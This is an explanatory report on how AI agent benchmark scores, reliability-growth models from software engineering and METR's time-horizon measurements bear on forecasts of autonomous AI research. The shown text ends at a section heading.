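# Why task-completion scores can overstate AI readiness for autonomous research and engineering

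## What a task-completion score measures

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Older benchmarks consisted of questions with short answers that a computer could compare with a key. Many newer ones require work such as fixing a bug in a program, filing an expense claim across several websites, or writing software that behaves like an existing product. The systems that attempt such work are called AI agents. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines an agent as a system that works toward goals autonomously. It uses tools such as a web browser or a code runner, acts in a loop, and determines for itself how to do the task.

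A task-completion score measures how much of a task, or what share of a set of tasks, an agent completes. For software, the grader is usually a set of tests, which are small programs that run the agent's code on some input and compare the result with the correct one. Designers often use hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, so that it cannot write code that handles only the tested inputs. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, asks for new source code that behaves the same way, and never reveals the tests. For reports, slides and other work that no simple program can check, the grader is often a person or a second language model that applies a rubric, a list of explicit criteria.

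Partial credit is a score for completing part of a task, such as the share of tests a program passes or of rubric items a report meets. Full correctness means meeting every stated requirement, for example passing all hidden tests. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the benchmark's threshold for success, which may be full correctness or something lower.

Forecasters use these scores to judge how close AI is to doing AI research itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, uses "AI R&D" to mean scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) also counts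 safety and security research, and stresses that automation comes in degrees, from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that run every stage. Autonomous AI R&D is at the far end of that range, where AI systems take the work from idea to usable result without a human fixing it. OpenAI has announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Whether a high score on research and engineering tasks shows that AI can soon do such work unaided depends on what the score doesn't measure.

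### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, each with ten equally weighted requirements. Agent A meets every requirement on nine tasks and none on the tenth. Agent B meets nine of the ten requirements on every task. Both meet 90 of the 100 requirements and so average 90%, but agent A has finished nine tasks and agent B has finished none.

Reporting two numbers shows the difference between agents A and B. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, scores each attempt from 0 to 1. The mean reward is the average score, which includes partial credit, and the full-pass rate is the share of attempts that score exactly 1. Both agents have a mean reward of 0.9, but A's full-pass rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.

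The mean reward only weakly constrains the full-pass rate when tasks have many requirements. If each task has k equal requirements, an unfinished attempt loses at least 1/k of the reward, so a mean reward of Q implies a full-pass rate of at least 1 − k(1 − Q). With ten requirements per task, a mean reward of 95% implies that the agent finished at least half the tasks, but with a hundred, the agent could get the same mean reward without finishing any. The median task in *ProgramBench* has 770 tests, and on tasks of that size an agent could pass 99.8% of the tests without finishing a single program.

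### Three gaps behind one number

A single score can hide the difference between completing part of a task and completing all of it, as with the two agents. It can also hide the difference between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably, and between meeting the graded criteria and producing usable work.

Even agent A's 90% is ambiguous, because over many runs of the benchmark A might fail the same task every time or fail each task one time in ten. Reliability, the probability of working without failure over a stated amount of use or number of attempts, separates these cases. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. Over ten attempts at each task, an agent that always fails one task in ten and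 never fails the other nine still scores 90%, while an agent that fails each task one time in ten scores about 35%.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, argues that users who know which kind of task an agent fails can send that kind elsewhere, but can't do this when failures are scattered across tasks. It adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to work alongside a person but not for full automation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails one task and always completes the others averages 1, while one that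 succeeds 90% of the time on every task averages 0.64. The researchers also object that a success rate treats all failures alike, so a formatting slip counts the same as a deleted file.

Some uses, though, need only one success. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts will succeed at least once in five tries about 97% of the time, and on all five about 3% of the time. The 97% figure is the right one if a person or program can pick out the successful attempt. This is why the success probability stated with a time horizon matters so much. A time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a statistical model predicts that an agent will succeed with that probability.

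The remaining gap concerns the grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive grade shows that the agent succeeded. Both conditions can fail for ordinary reasons. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returns an empty response passes those tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a paper on a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes a checker for the shortest walking route that checks only the waypoints and would therefore accept a driving route.

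Graders also err when a rigid check rejects a good answer over harmless formatting, so a score can understate usefulness as well as overstate it. Incomplete coverage is a more systematic problem. Yang and colleagues point out that any finite set of tests checks less than the full behaviour of a program. Machine grading also pushes benchmarks toward tasks that a machine can score, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators about this. Real research is full of tasks that Toner and colleagues call "messy", with imprecise goals, a great deal of context, other people to deal with and no easy test of success. Benchmarks contain few of them because clean tasks are easier to write and grade.

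### Why designers give partial credit

Benchmark designers give partial credit because a pass/fail score carries almost no information when the tasks are too hard. If every agent scores zero, nobody can rank the agents or tell whether a new one improves on the last. Khanal and colleagues compare an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks with one that completes a single subtask. The first is plainly better, but both score zero under pass/fail scoring. Partial credit also helps with diagnosis. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, uses it to separate near misses from early breakdowns, which probably need different fixes.

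All-or-nothing scoring also distorts change over time, making steady improvement on the parts of a task look like a long standstill followed by a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. At 50% per requirement, it completes the whole task about 0.1% of the time. At 70% it does so about 3% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%.

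Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring might explain why new abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the debate over this explanation. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks on which partial-credit scores also jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that researchers identify a smoothly improving measure only after they have seen the natural measure jump. In that case, the smooth measure is less useful to forecasters who need advance warning.

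Partial credit has its own drawbacks, most obviously that the score depends on how the designer divides the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, groups individual steps into checkpoints and reports complete success beside three looser scores. If agent B's ten requirements were grouped this way into two checkpoints of five, its one omission would fail one checkpoint but not the other. The same work would then score 90% by steps, 50% by completed checkpoints and 0% by complete success.

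Equal weights can also reward the wrong things, so some designers mark certain items as critical. In *Bank-World*, failing a mandatory item sets the whole score to zero. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, judged that a similar rule in an earlier benchmark often erased meaningful progress, so its formula gives proportional credit while preserving the importance of critical items.

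Partial credit is a poor measure of how far an agent's work is from a finished product. Yang and colleagues publish the share of tests that each agent passes but consider it meaningful only for comparing models, since one failed test can imply a fundamental flaw. *OSWorld 2.0* likewise keeps complete success as its primary metric. Chan and colleagues similarly caution that scores on AI R&D benchmarks in general can show that automation is getting closer but might not show how far away it is.

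### What would make the inference sound

A task-completion score of 90% can mean that nine tenths of the job is done, but only if failures take little effort to notice and repair, and the remaining part is no harder than the finished part.

Errors have to be noticed before they can be corrected. Suppose an agent delivers a hundred results and ten are wrong. If the wrong ones crash or come back blank, a reviewer looks at ten. If they look just like the others, the reviewer has to check all hundred, which may be almost as much work as producing them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for judging business agents by how well their failures can be caught. It holds that an agent with an 80% success rate may be ready or unready, depending on whether the organisation can identify the other 20% and send those cases to a person, and on how much the review adds to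 the cost. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a task can be cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify. Automation pays when an agent costs less than the wage, while verification pays only when an expert can check the result for less than the most anyone would spend on checking it.

Dependability matters much less when checking takes almost no effort. An agent with an independent one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt needs ten attempts on average to succeed. If an automatic check rejects every bad attempt, the user sees only the good result. Repeated attempts don't help Agent B as long as every attempt leaves something out.

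The two invented agents' equal scores are fair if supplying the missing tenth of a task takes a tenth of the task's effort. Agent B then leaves one task's worth of work spread over ten tasks, the same amount that agent A leaves. But suppose that whoever repairs B's output must first spend four tenths of a task's effort understanding it. Each repair then takes half a task's effort, and ten repairs take as much effort as five tasks. Autonomous R&D requires even more, because the AI systems themselves have to notice what is missing and repair it.

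The condition about difficulty is the most contested. Agents often earn partial credit on the easiest subtasks first, sometimes because the benchmark is designed that way. Khanal and colleagues, for example, arrange the subtasks in their benchmark from simplest to hardest. In one task, a program sends far too many queries to its database. An agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent can therefore score 0.60 with a fix that damages the data and fails the tests.

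The same doubt applies across whole fields of work. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, those who expected fast progress argued that each automated task speeds up the automation of the rest. Those who expected slow progress replied that the tasks being automated now may be systematically different from the rest, because they are unusually easy to define, describe and assess. Benchmark scores alone can't easily settle this, since both sides predict that the scores will rise for a while. An older and better-measured version of the problem appears in software engineering, where reliability-growth models describe how a program's failure rate falls as testers find and fix its faults.

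## How software defects decline under testing

A program can contain a defect for years without failing, because a defect causes a failure only when some input triggers it. Testers look for such inputs, and programmers fix the defects those inputs expose. Since the early 1970s, engineers have built mathematical models of how reliability grows through this process, mainly to decide when a program is ready for release.

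The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter of a report on US defence systems, explains that software, unlike hardware, doesn't wear out, and that the same input gives the same result every time. Failures look random only because nobody can predict which inputs users will supply, or when.

Cutting the failure rate of a product that already works most of the time to a tenth could take a fixed number of extra hours of testing, ten times the hours spent so far, or several hundred times as many, depending on the model of how defects decline. The same uncertainty applies to task-completion scores, since going from 90% to 99% cuts failures tenfold, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%.

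### Three models of reliability growth

Goel and Okumoto published one of the simplest models in 1979. It gives the expected number of defects that testers have found by time t as

a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Here a is the expected total number of defects in the program, b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining defect, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Time means the amount of testing. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) compared several measures of testing time on software from the computer maker Tandem. Hours of program execution worked, but calendar time and the number of tests gave no credible results.

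If a program starts with an average of a defects, a·e^(−bt) remain on average after t hours of testing, and the program's hourly failure rate is b times the number remaining. Each hour of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining defects, as in radioactive decay, so a tenfold reduction always takes ln(10)/b hours, or about 2.3/b. If a program starts with 50 defects and b is 0.0023 per hour, an average of 5 remain after 1,000 hours, 0.5 after 2,000 hours and 0.05 after 3,000 hours. The first 1,000 hours remove 45 defects on average, while the second 1,000 remove only 4.5.

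The power-law model is much less optimistic. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015) traces it to Duane, who in 1964 tracked failures of complex aircraft accessories during development. When Duane plotted the cumulative number of failures against cumulative test time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Crow turned this pattern into a statistical model in 1974, and a US Army analysis agency, AMSAA, popularised it, so engineers often call it the Crow-AMSAA model. The failure rate after testing time T is

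μβT^(β − 1),

where μ sets the overall scale and β sets the direction and speed of change. If β is below 1, the product becomes more reliable. If β equals 1, nothing changes, and if it is above 1, the product gets worse. The mean time between failures is the reciprocal of the failure rate, so it grows as T^g, where g = 1 − β. To make it ten times longer, testers have to multiply the total testing time by 10^(1/g). That factor is 100 when g is 0.5, about 316 when g is 0.4 and about 2,150 when g is 0.3.

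Both models need failure data to estimate their parameters. In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) instead derived a worst case from the number of defects alone. They restated the argument in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002). The argument assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, that testers notice every failure, and that programmers immediately and correctly repair the defect behind it. It also assumes that removing one defect does not change how often the others cause failures, and that different defects cause failures on different inputs, so that their failure rates add up.

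Consider a single defect that causes failures at random at a rate of λ per hour. It escapes T hours of testing with probability e^(−λT). If it escapes, it adds λ to the program's later failure rate, so its expected contribution is λe^(−λT). A defect with a high λ contributes little because testing almost certainly finds it. One with a low λ contributes little because it rarely causes a failure. The worst defect lies in between, and calculus locates it: the derivative of λe^(−λT) with respect to λ is e^(−λT)(1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. The contribution is then 1/(eT). No defect can contribute more than that on average, whatever its rate, so N defects together contribute at most

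N/(eT).

A program of 10,000 lines with 5 defects per thousand lines has 50 defects. After 1,000 hours of testing and repair, the bound on its failure rate is 50/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.018 failures per hour, which is about one failure per 54 hours. In the worst case, each defect causes a failure once per 1,000 hours on average. Testing then finds about 32 of the 50 defects, and the remaining 18 together make the program fail about every 54 hours. To guarantee at most one failure per 1,000 hours, the testers would need about 18,400 hours, or just over two years of nonstop execution. Even this guarantee applies only to the average over many such programs, and a single program can fail more often.

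The bound is inversely proportional to T, so a guarantee ten times as strong requires ten times as much testing. The table compares the three models for a program that has already had 1,000 hours of testing.

| Further cut in the failure rate | Total hours, Goel-Okumoto (b = 0.0023) | Total hours, worst-case bound | Total hours, power law (g = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2,000 | 10,000 | 316,000 |
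| 100 times | 3,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 1,000 times | 4,000 | 1 million | 32 billion |

### Why the models disagree about the last defects

In the Goel-Okumoto model every defect is equally easy to find. Real defects differ enormously, and testing finds the conspicuous ones first.

Suppose the 50 defects fall into five groups of ten. Each defect in the first group causes a failure once per 10 hours on average, and in the other groups once per 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours, respectively. At the start, the program fails a little more than once an hour. After 100 hours of testing and repair, it fails about once in 21 hours, a 96% cut in the failure rate, although about 33 of the 50 defects remain. After 1,000 hours it fails about once in 213 hours, with about 23 defects left, and after 10,000 hours about once in 2,180 hours, with about 13 left. Each tenfold gain takes ten times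 as much testing because each group of defects is ten times harder to trigger than the one before.

Experiments support the idea that some defects are easier to trigger than others. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers ran software many times on independently generated inputs to estimate the failure rate of each error separately. According to the report, the rates varied so widely that they invalidated many popular growth models. The logarithm of the software's overall failure rate fell almost in a straight line as more errors were corrected, which means each repair cut the failure rate by roughly the same proportion. If all defects had been equally easy to trigger, each repair would have cut it by the same absolute amount.

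Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, use the way programs branch to offer an explanation for why some defects cause failures far more often than others. A defect deep inside a program causes a failure only if execution takes a particular branch at each of many decision points. The chance of reaching it is the product of many probabilities, and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, was between about 2.6 and 3.5 for five versions of an IBM product. If σ is 3, a defect one standard deviation above the mean of the curve causes failures about 400 times as often as a defect one standard deviation below it.

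They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines that processes antenna designs for the European Space Agency. They measured how often 28 known faults caused failures, and the results were close to the predicted distribution. A single program is weak evidence, however, and the log-normal curve was a poor fit for how often the most and least used parts of the code ran. Rare defects lie at one of those extremes. If the assumption holds, the bound tightens to N/(√(2π)·σT). With this program's spread (σ) of 2.2, the guarantee for 50 defects and 1,000 hours of testing improves from at most one failure per 54 hours to at most one per 110. A further tenfold improvement still requires ten times as much testing.

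The models also differ on whether defects ever run out. Goel and Okumoto's formula levels off at a, because a finite amount of code should contain a finite number of defects. In the power-law model, the expected number of failures grows forever. Suppose a program follows the power law with g at 0.4 and is failing once every 54 hours after 1,000 hours of testing. It will have failed about 31 times by then, and about 122 times by 10,000 hours. Fifty defects can't cause 122 failures if programmers correctly repair each one the first time it causes a failure. So where a power law keeps fitting the data, either the program has a very large number of defects or new ones are being added.

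Programmers add new defects to software during testing. According to Wood, repairs introduce defects that tests are less likely to catch, because retesting is usually less thorough than the original testing. Developers also add features during this time. Wood considers the idea that failures never run out wrong in theory but possibly true in practice, because a company rewrites its code before anyone has found all the defects.

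Some repairs don't work the first time. Bishop and Bloomfield handle this by multiplying their bound by d, the number of failures a defect causes before someone fixes it. If d is 3, the guarantee in the worked example weakens from one failure per 54 hours to one per 18. A failure rate can also stop falling. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes a rate that declines exponentially at first and then stays constant for a long period. During that period, more testing of the same kind brings no improvement.

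The rarest defects may not be worth removing. Adams (1984), in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, asked whether customers should install repairs for defects that hadn't yet troubled them, since each repair could contain a design error of its own. Adams found that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of defects that caused frequent failures, which turned up early in a product's service life. In nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. Once customers had used the code for some hundreds of months in total, a typical user did better to leave newly found defects alone until they caused a problem.

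A developer who repairs the few defects that cause the most failures gets most of the available reliability for a small part of the effort. That helps when a program only needs to work most of the time, but it is less reassuring where a single failure can do great damage, because a defect that rarely causes failures can still cause a serious one.

### Why defect density is a poor guide to reliability

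Defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code, counts every defect equally, however often it causes failures. Suppose two programs of 10,000 lines each have 50 defects, which gives both a density of 5. In the first program, each defect causes a failure once per 10 hours on average, so the program fails about five times an hour. In the second, each defect causes a failure once per 100,000 hours on average, so the program fails about once every 2,000 hours.

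Engineers can count only the defects they have found. A high count may mean that the code is bad, or that testing was thorough and few defects remain. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) reports the second pattern in two releases of a large commercial system. The modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest afterwards, and the modules with the most faults after release had been among the cleanest in testing. In one release, 93% of the faults that testers found before release were in modules with no faults afterwards, compared with 77% in the other.

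Later studies got the opposite result. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the analysis on five releases of Ericsson's software for mobile telephone exchanges. Only 2% to 26% of the faults found before release were in modules that had no faults found after release. An earlier replication by Andersson and Runeson had found 13% to 36% in three projects. In both replications, modules that were fault-prone before release tended to remain so afterwards.

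The replications used somewhat different definitions. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no records from actual operation, so they counted faults found in tests at customers' sites as post-release faults. Including faults from operation could only have lowered their percentages further, so this difference in definitions can't explain the disagreement. Differences in testing effort might explain it. Testers who concentrate on some modules find many defects there and leave few behind, whereas if they spread their effort evenly, the worst modules show many defects both before and after release. None of the three studies had data on effort, although Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite another group that attributed a similar inconsistency between two projects to uneven testing and review.

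Their figures for whole releases also show that fault density before release can mislead. In one release, testers found 1.06 faults per thousand lines before release, the lowest of the five, and 0.65 afterwards. In another, they found 2.41 before release and 0.20 afterwards. A manager who chose between the two by their pre-release density would have chosen the one with about three times the fault density after release.

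Density is still useful for estimating N. Across the original study and both replications, total fault density ranged from about 0.7 to 6.6 faults per thousand lines, so the 5 used in the worked example is realistic for telecommunications software before testing. Across the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, densities in the same phase of testing varied by up to a factor of four. A fourfold error in N would change the guarantee in the worked example by the same factor, from one failure per 54 hours to one per 14 or one per 216.

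Reliability also depends on the mix of inputs a program receives in real use, which engineers call its operational profile. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) considers the fact that a result applies only to a particular profile to be one of the main problems of reliability testing. In the antenna program experiment, Bishop and Bloomfield ran the program with two different mixes of input while its defects stayed the same, and some parts of the code ran ten times as often with one mix as with the other.

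### The limits of testing

Another way to estimate reliability is to run a product many times and count the failures. If it fails f times in n runs, the estimated reliability is 1 − f/n. The National Research Council lists this as the Nelson model, and a benchmark's success rate is calculated the same way. The model's weakness is obvious when there are no failures, because the estimate is then 100% even after very few runs.

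The rule of three gives a more cautious answer. If a product fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a product passes n runs in a row, its failure probability could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. A tester needs about 30 successes in a row to show 90% reliability, 300 to show 99% and 3,000 to show 99.9%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The same rule works for time. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one failure in 333 hours.

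This is a stronger guarantee than one failure per 54 hours, but the rule of three applies only if the product ran without failing and nobody changed it. The N/(eT) bound allows any number of failures and repairs during testing, but requires an estimate of N.

Neither helps much when the required reliability is very high. Bishop and Bloomfield restate a 1993 result from Littlewood and Strigini's paper on very dependable software. If all failure rates seem equally likely at the outset, and a program then runs for time T₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T₀/(T₀ + t). A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of getting through another year. For a 90% chance it needs nine failure-free years, and for a 99% chance it needs 99.

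Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion in 1991, arguing that it is infeasible to measure life-critical software's reliability by experiment. Bishop and Bloomfield summarise their extrapolations as requiring a testing time of about t/(1 − R), where R is the required probability of running for time t without failure. To meet a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion hours, testing would take about a billion hours, or 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 114 years. Under the worst-case bound, a program with several defects could need even longer.

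Engineers can get round this problem if they have reason to think that a program contains no defects at all. If nine out of ten programs built in a certain way are perfect, a program built that way has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs, and passing tests raises that chance. Bishop and Bloomfield found that even a modest probability of perfection greatly improves the prediction, but they acknowledged that it is hard to make a convincing case for such a belief. A formal proof that the program meets a precise specification for every possible input can supply part of that case.

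### How well growth models predict

Wood's study at Tandem is among the more favourable tests of growth models. Wood fitted nine of them to data from four software releases and compared the predictions with the defects that customers found in the first year. The Goel-Okumoto model did best. It predicted 33 remaining defects for the first release, and customers found 34. It predicted 33 for the second and third releases combined, and customers found 28. For the fourth, it predicted 10 and customers found 9.

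Those results look better than they are, as Wood acknowledges, because Wood had to change the data or the model for each release. The estimates could also be very unstable before enough data had come in. Seven weeks into testing the third release, the model predicted 5,000 total defects when Wood measured testing in hours, and 400 when Wood measured it as a percentage of the planned hours. The right number was about 100, and the estimates began to settle one week later.

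A National Research Council panel was more sceptical. It accepted growth models for planning how much testing a new system would need, when there is little else to go on, and for tracking progress during development if the models' assumptions hold. It didn't support using them to predict when a system would reach its required reliability, unless they had first been comprehensively validated. The panel expected validation to usually show that the models can't predict "past the very near future".

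One reason was that testing conditions change. If engineers first test a system in the cold and repair what fails, and then test it in the heat, it may fail more often than before even though it has fewer defects. For software, the National Research Council considered the most important problem to be that repairs sometimes introduce new defects, which can make the software less reliable. It also noted that modern developers aim for software that passes every automated test, which leaves no failure data to fit a growth model to. If the tests were not comprehensive, a perfect result might not reflect the software's reliability.

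Newer methods still face much the same difficulty. Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, note that growth models perform poorly when defect data are scarce, as they usually are early in testing and in safety-critical software. They trained a neural network on artificial defect histories and tested it on 60 real ones, where it predicted up to 23.3% more accurately than the traditional models. Accuracy in predicting the time to the next failure has received less attention. Jones (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, reported reading many papers on models of this kind without finding one that compared predicted times with actual ones.

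The formulas therefore show what follows from given assumptions more reliably than they forecast results. A real program may improve faster or more slowly than any of them predicts. But wherever defects differ widely in how often they cause failures, the early part of the curve is a poor guide to the end.

### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The N/(eT) bound applies to programs written by AI agents if its conditions hold, because its derivation doesn't depend on who wrote the code. As in other programs, only some inputs trigger defects, and some defects cause failures far more often than others. However, N and σ might differ for these programs, because estimates of both come largely from software that people wrote, and agents may make different mistakes.

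The condition that testers notice every failure is harder to meet in research than in telephony. A dropped call is easy to notice, but an analysis script with a sign error may run to the end and print a plausible number. If nobody notices the error, nobody repairs it, and those hours of use shouldn't count towards T. Benchmarks with hidden tests also limit repairs, because the agent can repair only the defects it finds with its own tests.

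Benchmark tests also differ from real use. A score that counts each test once gives a rarely used option the same weight as the program's main function. If an agent's program fails 5% of the tests, users may hardly notice if those tests all concern rare options, but the program is useless if they concern something every user does. Even a perfect score proves little about rare failures. If the 770 tests of the median *ProgramBench* task were a random sample of real use, a program that passed them all could still fail about once in 257 uses, by the rule of three.

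Rerunning the same test suite gives less and less information. Wood observed that code "learns the old tests", because programmers have already repaired the defects that those tests would catch. An agent's own tests likewise become less informative as it keeps revising its program until they pass.

Reliability growth models fit less well when the product under test is the agent itself. Correcting one of its reports doesn't improve the next unless the agent keeps a record of its mistakes or its developer changes it. The rule of three suits an unchanged agent better. An agent that completes all 100 tasks in a benchmark could still fail up to about 3% of similar tasks, assuming the tasks are a random sample of the work and failures are independent. A hundred successes on the same task are weaker evidence than successes on a hundred different tasks, because repeated attempts miss the same weaknesses.

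When a developer replaces the underlying AI model, the result is a new product, and the old test record no longer applies directly. The new model may fail less often on everything at once, which individual repairs would not achieve. The factor of 316 in the power-law example applies to testing and repairing a single product, so it does not forecast how long AI developers will need to raise a success rate from 90% to 99%.

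AI may also make testing much faster. The T in these formulas is total execution time, so a hundred copies of a program running in parallel can accumulate 1,000 hours in ten. Agents can write the test inputs, run them and attempt the repairs without waiting for a human tester. Code review can find defects without relying on execution time, since a reviewer can spot a defect by reading the code before a rare input triggers it. These methods save the most time on software that runs quickly and has a clear standard of correctness. When a single trial is a training run that takes weeks, a thousand hours of testing may cover only a handful of trials.

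## METR's time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% reliability

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled people. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours. This puts systems from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to models that complete tasks of many hours on one scale. But 50% is a low success rate, and the horizon gets shorter as the required rate rises. How much shorter it is at 99% depends on how success rates change with task length, which nobody has measured at such high reliability.

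### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, each scored by a program. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven, from a benchmark called RE-Bench, are eight-hour machine-learning engineering problems.

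METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to make timed attempts at most of the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Where it has no usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026.

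Agents then attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study and six more recently. If a task has a graded score, Kwa and colleagues turn it into a pass or a fail with a threshold that represents human performance, so partial credit plays no part. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success probability p:

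h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The hours in a time horizon measure task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people started each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project may need far less time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues from METR's own code.

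### Current values, and where the scale runs out

In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had the longest 50% horizon, at about 110 minutes. The leading models' 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter and had doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

By March 2026 the best measured model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gave it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of just over an hour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% figure. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, so there were few long ones left for measuring where it starts to fail. Excluding the tasks METR has made public cuts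 the 50% estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of four RE-Bench tasks.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, but judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

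METR published its next round of results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress was less impressive on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

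The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

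One of the original study's main authors had drawn a similar distinction in a note on limitations that METR published in January 2026. The author stands by the long-run trend but considers individual horizons imprecise and says they differ greatly between fields. Horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. The author also does not think users can delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. Some tasks, where failure has serious consequences and results are hard to verify, need a success probability of 98% or more to be worth automating.

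### The half-life model

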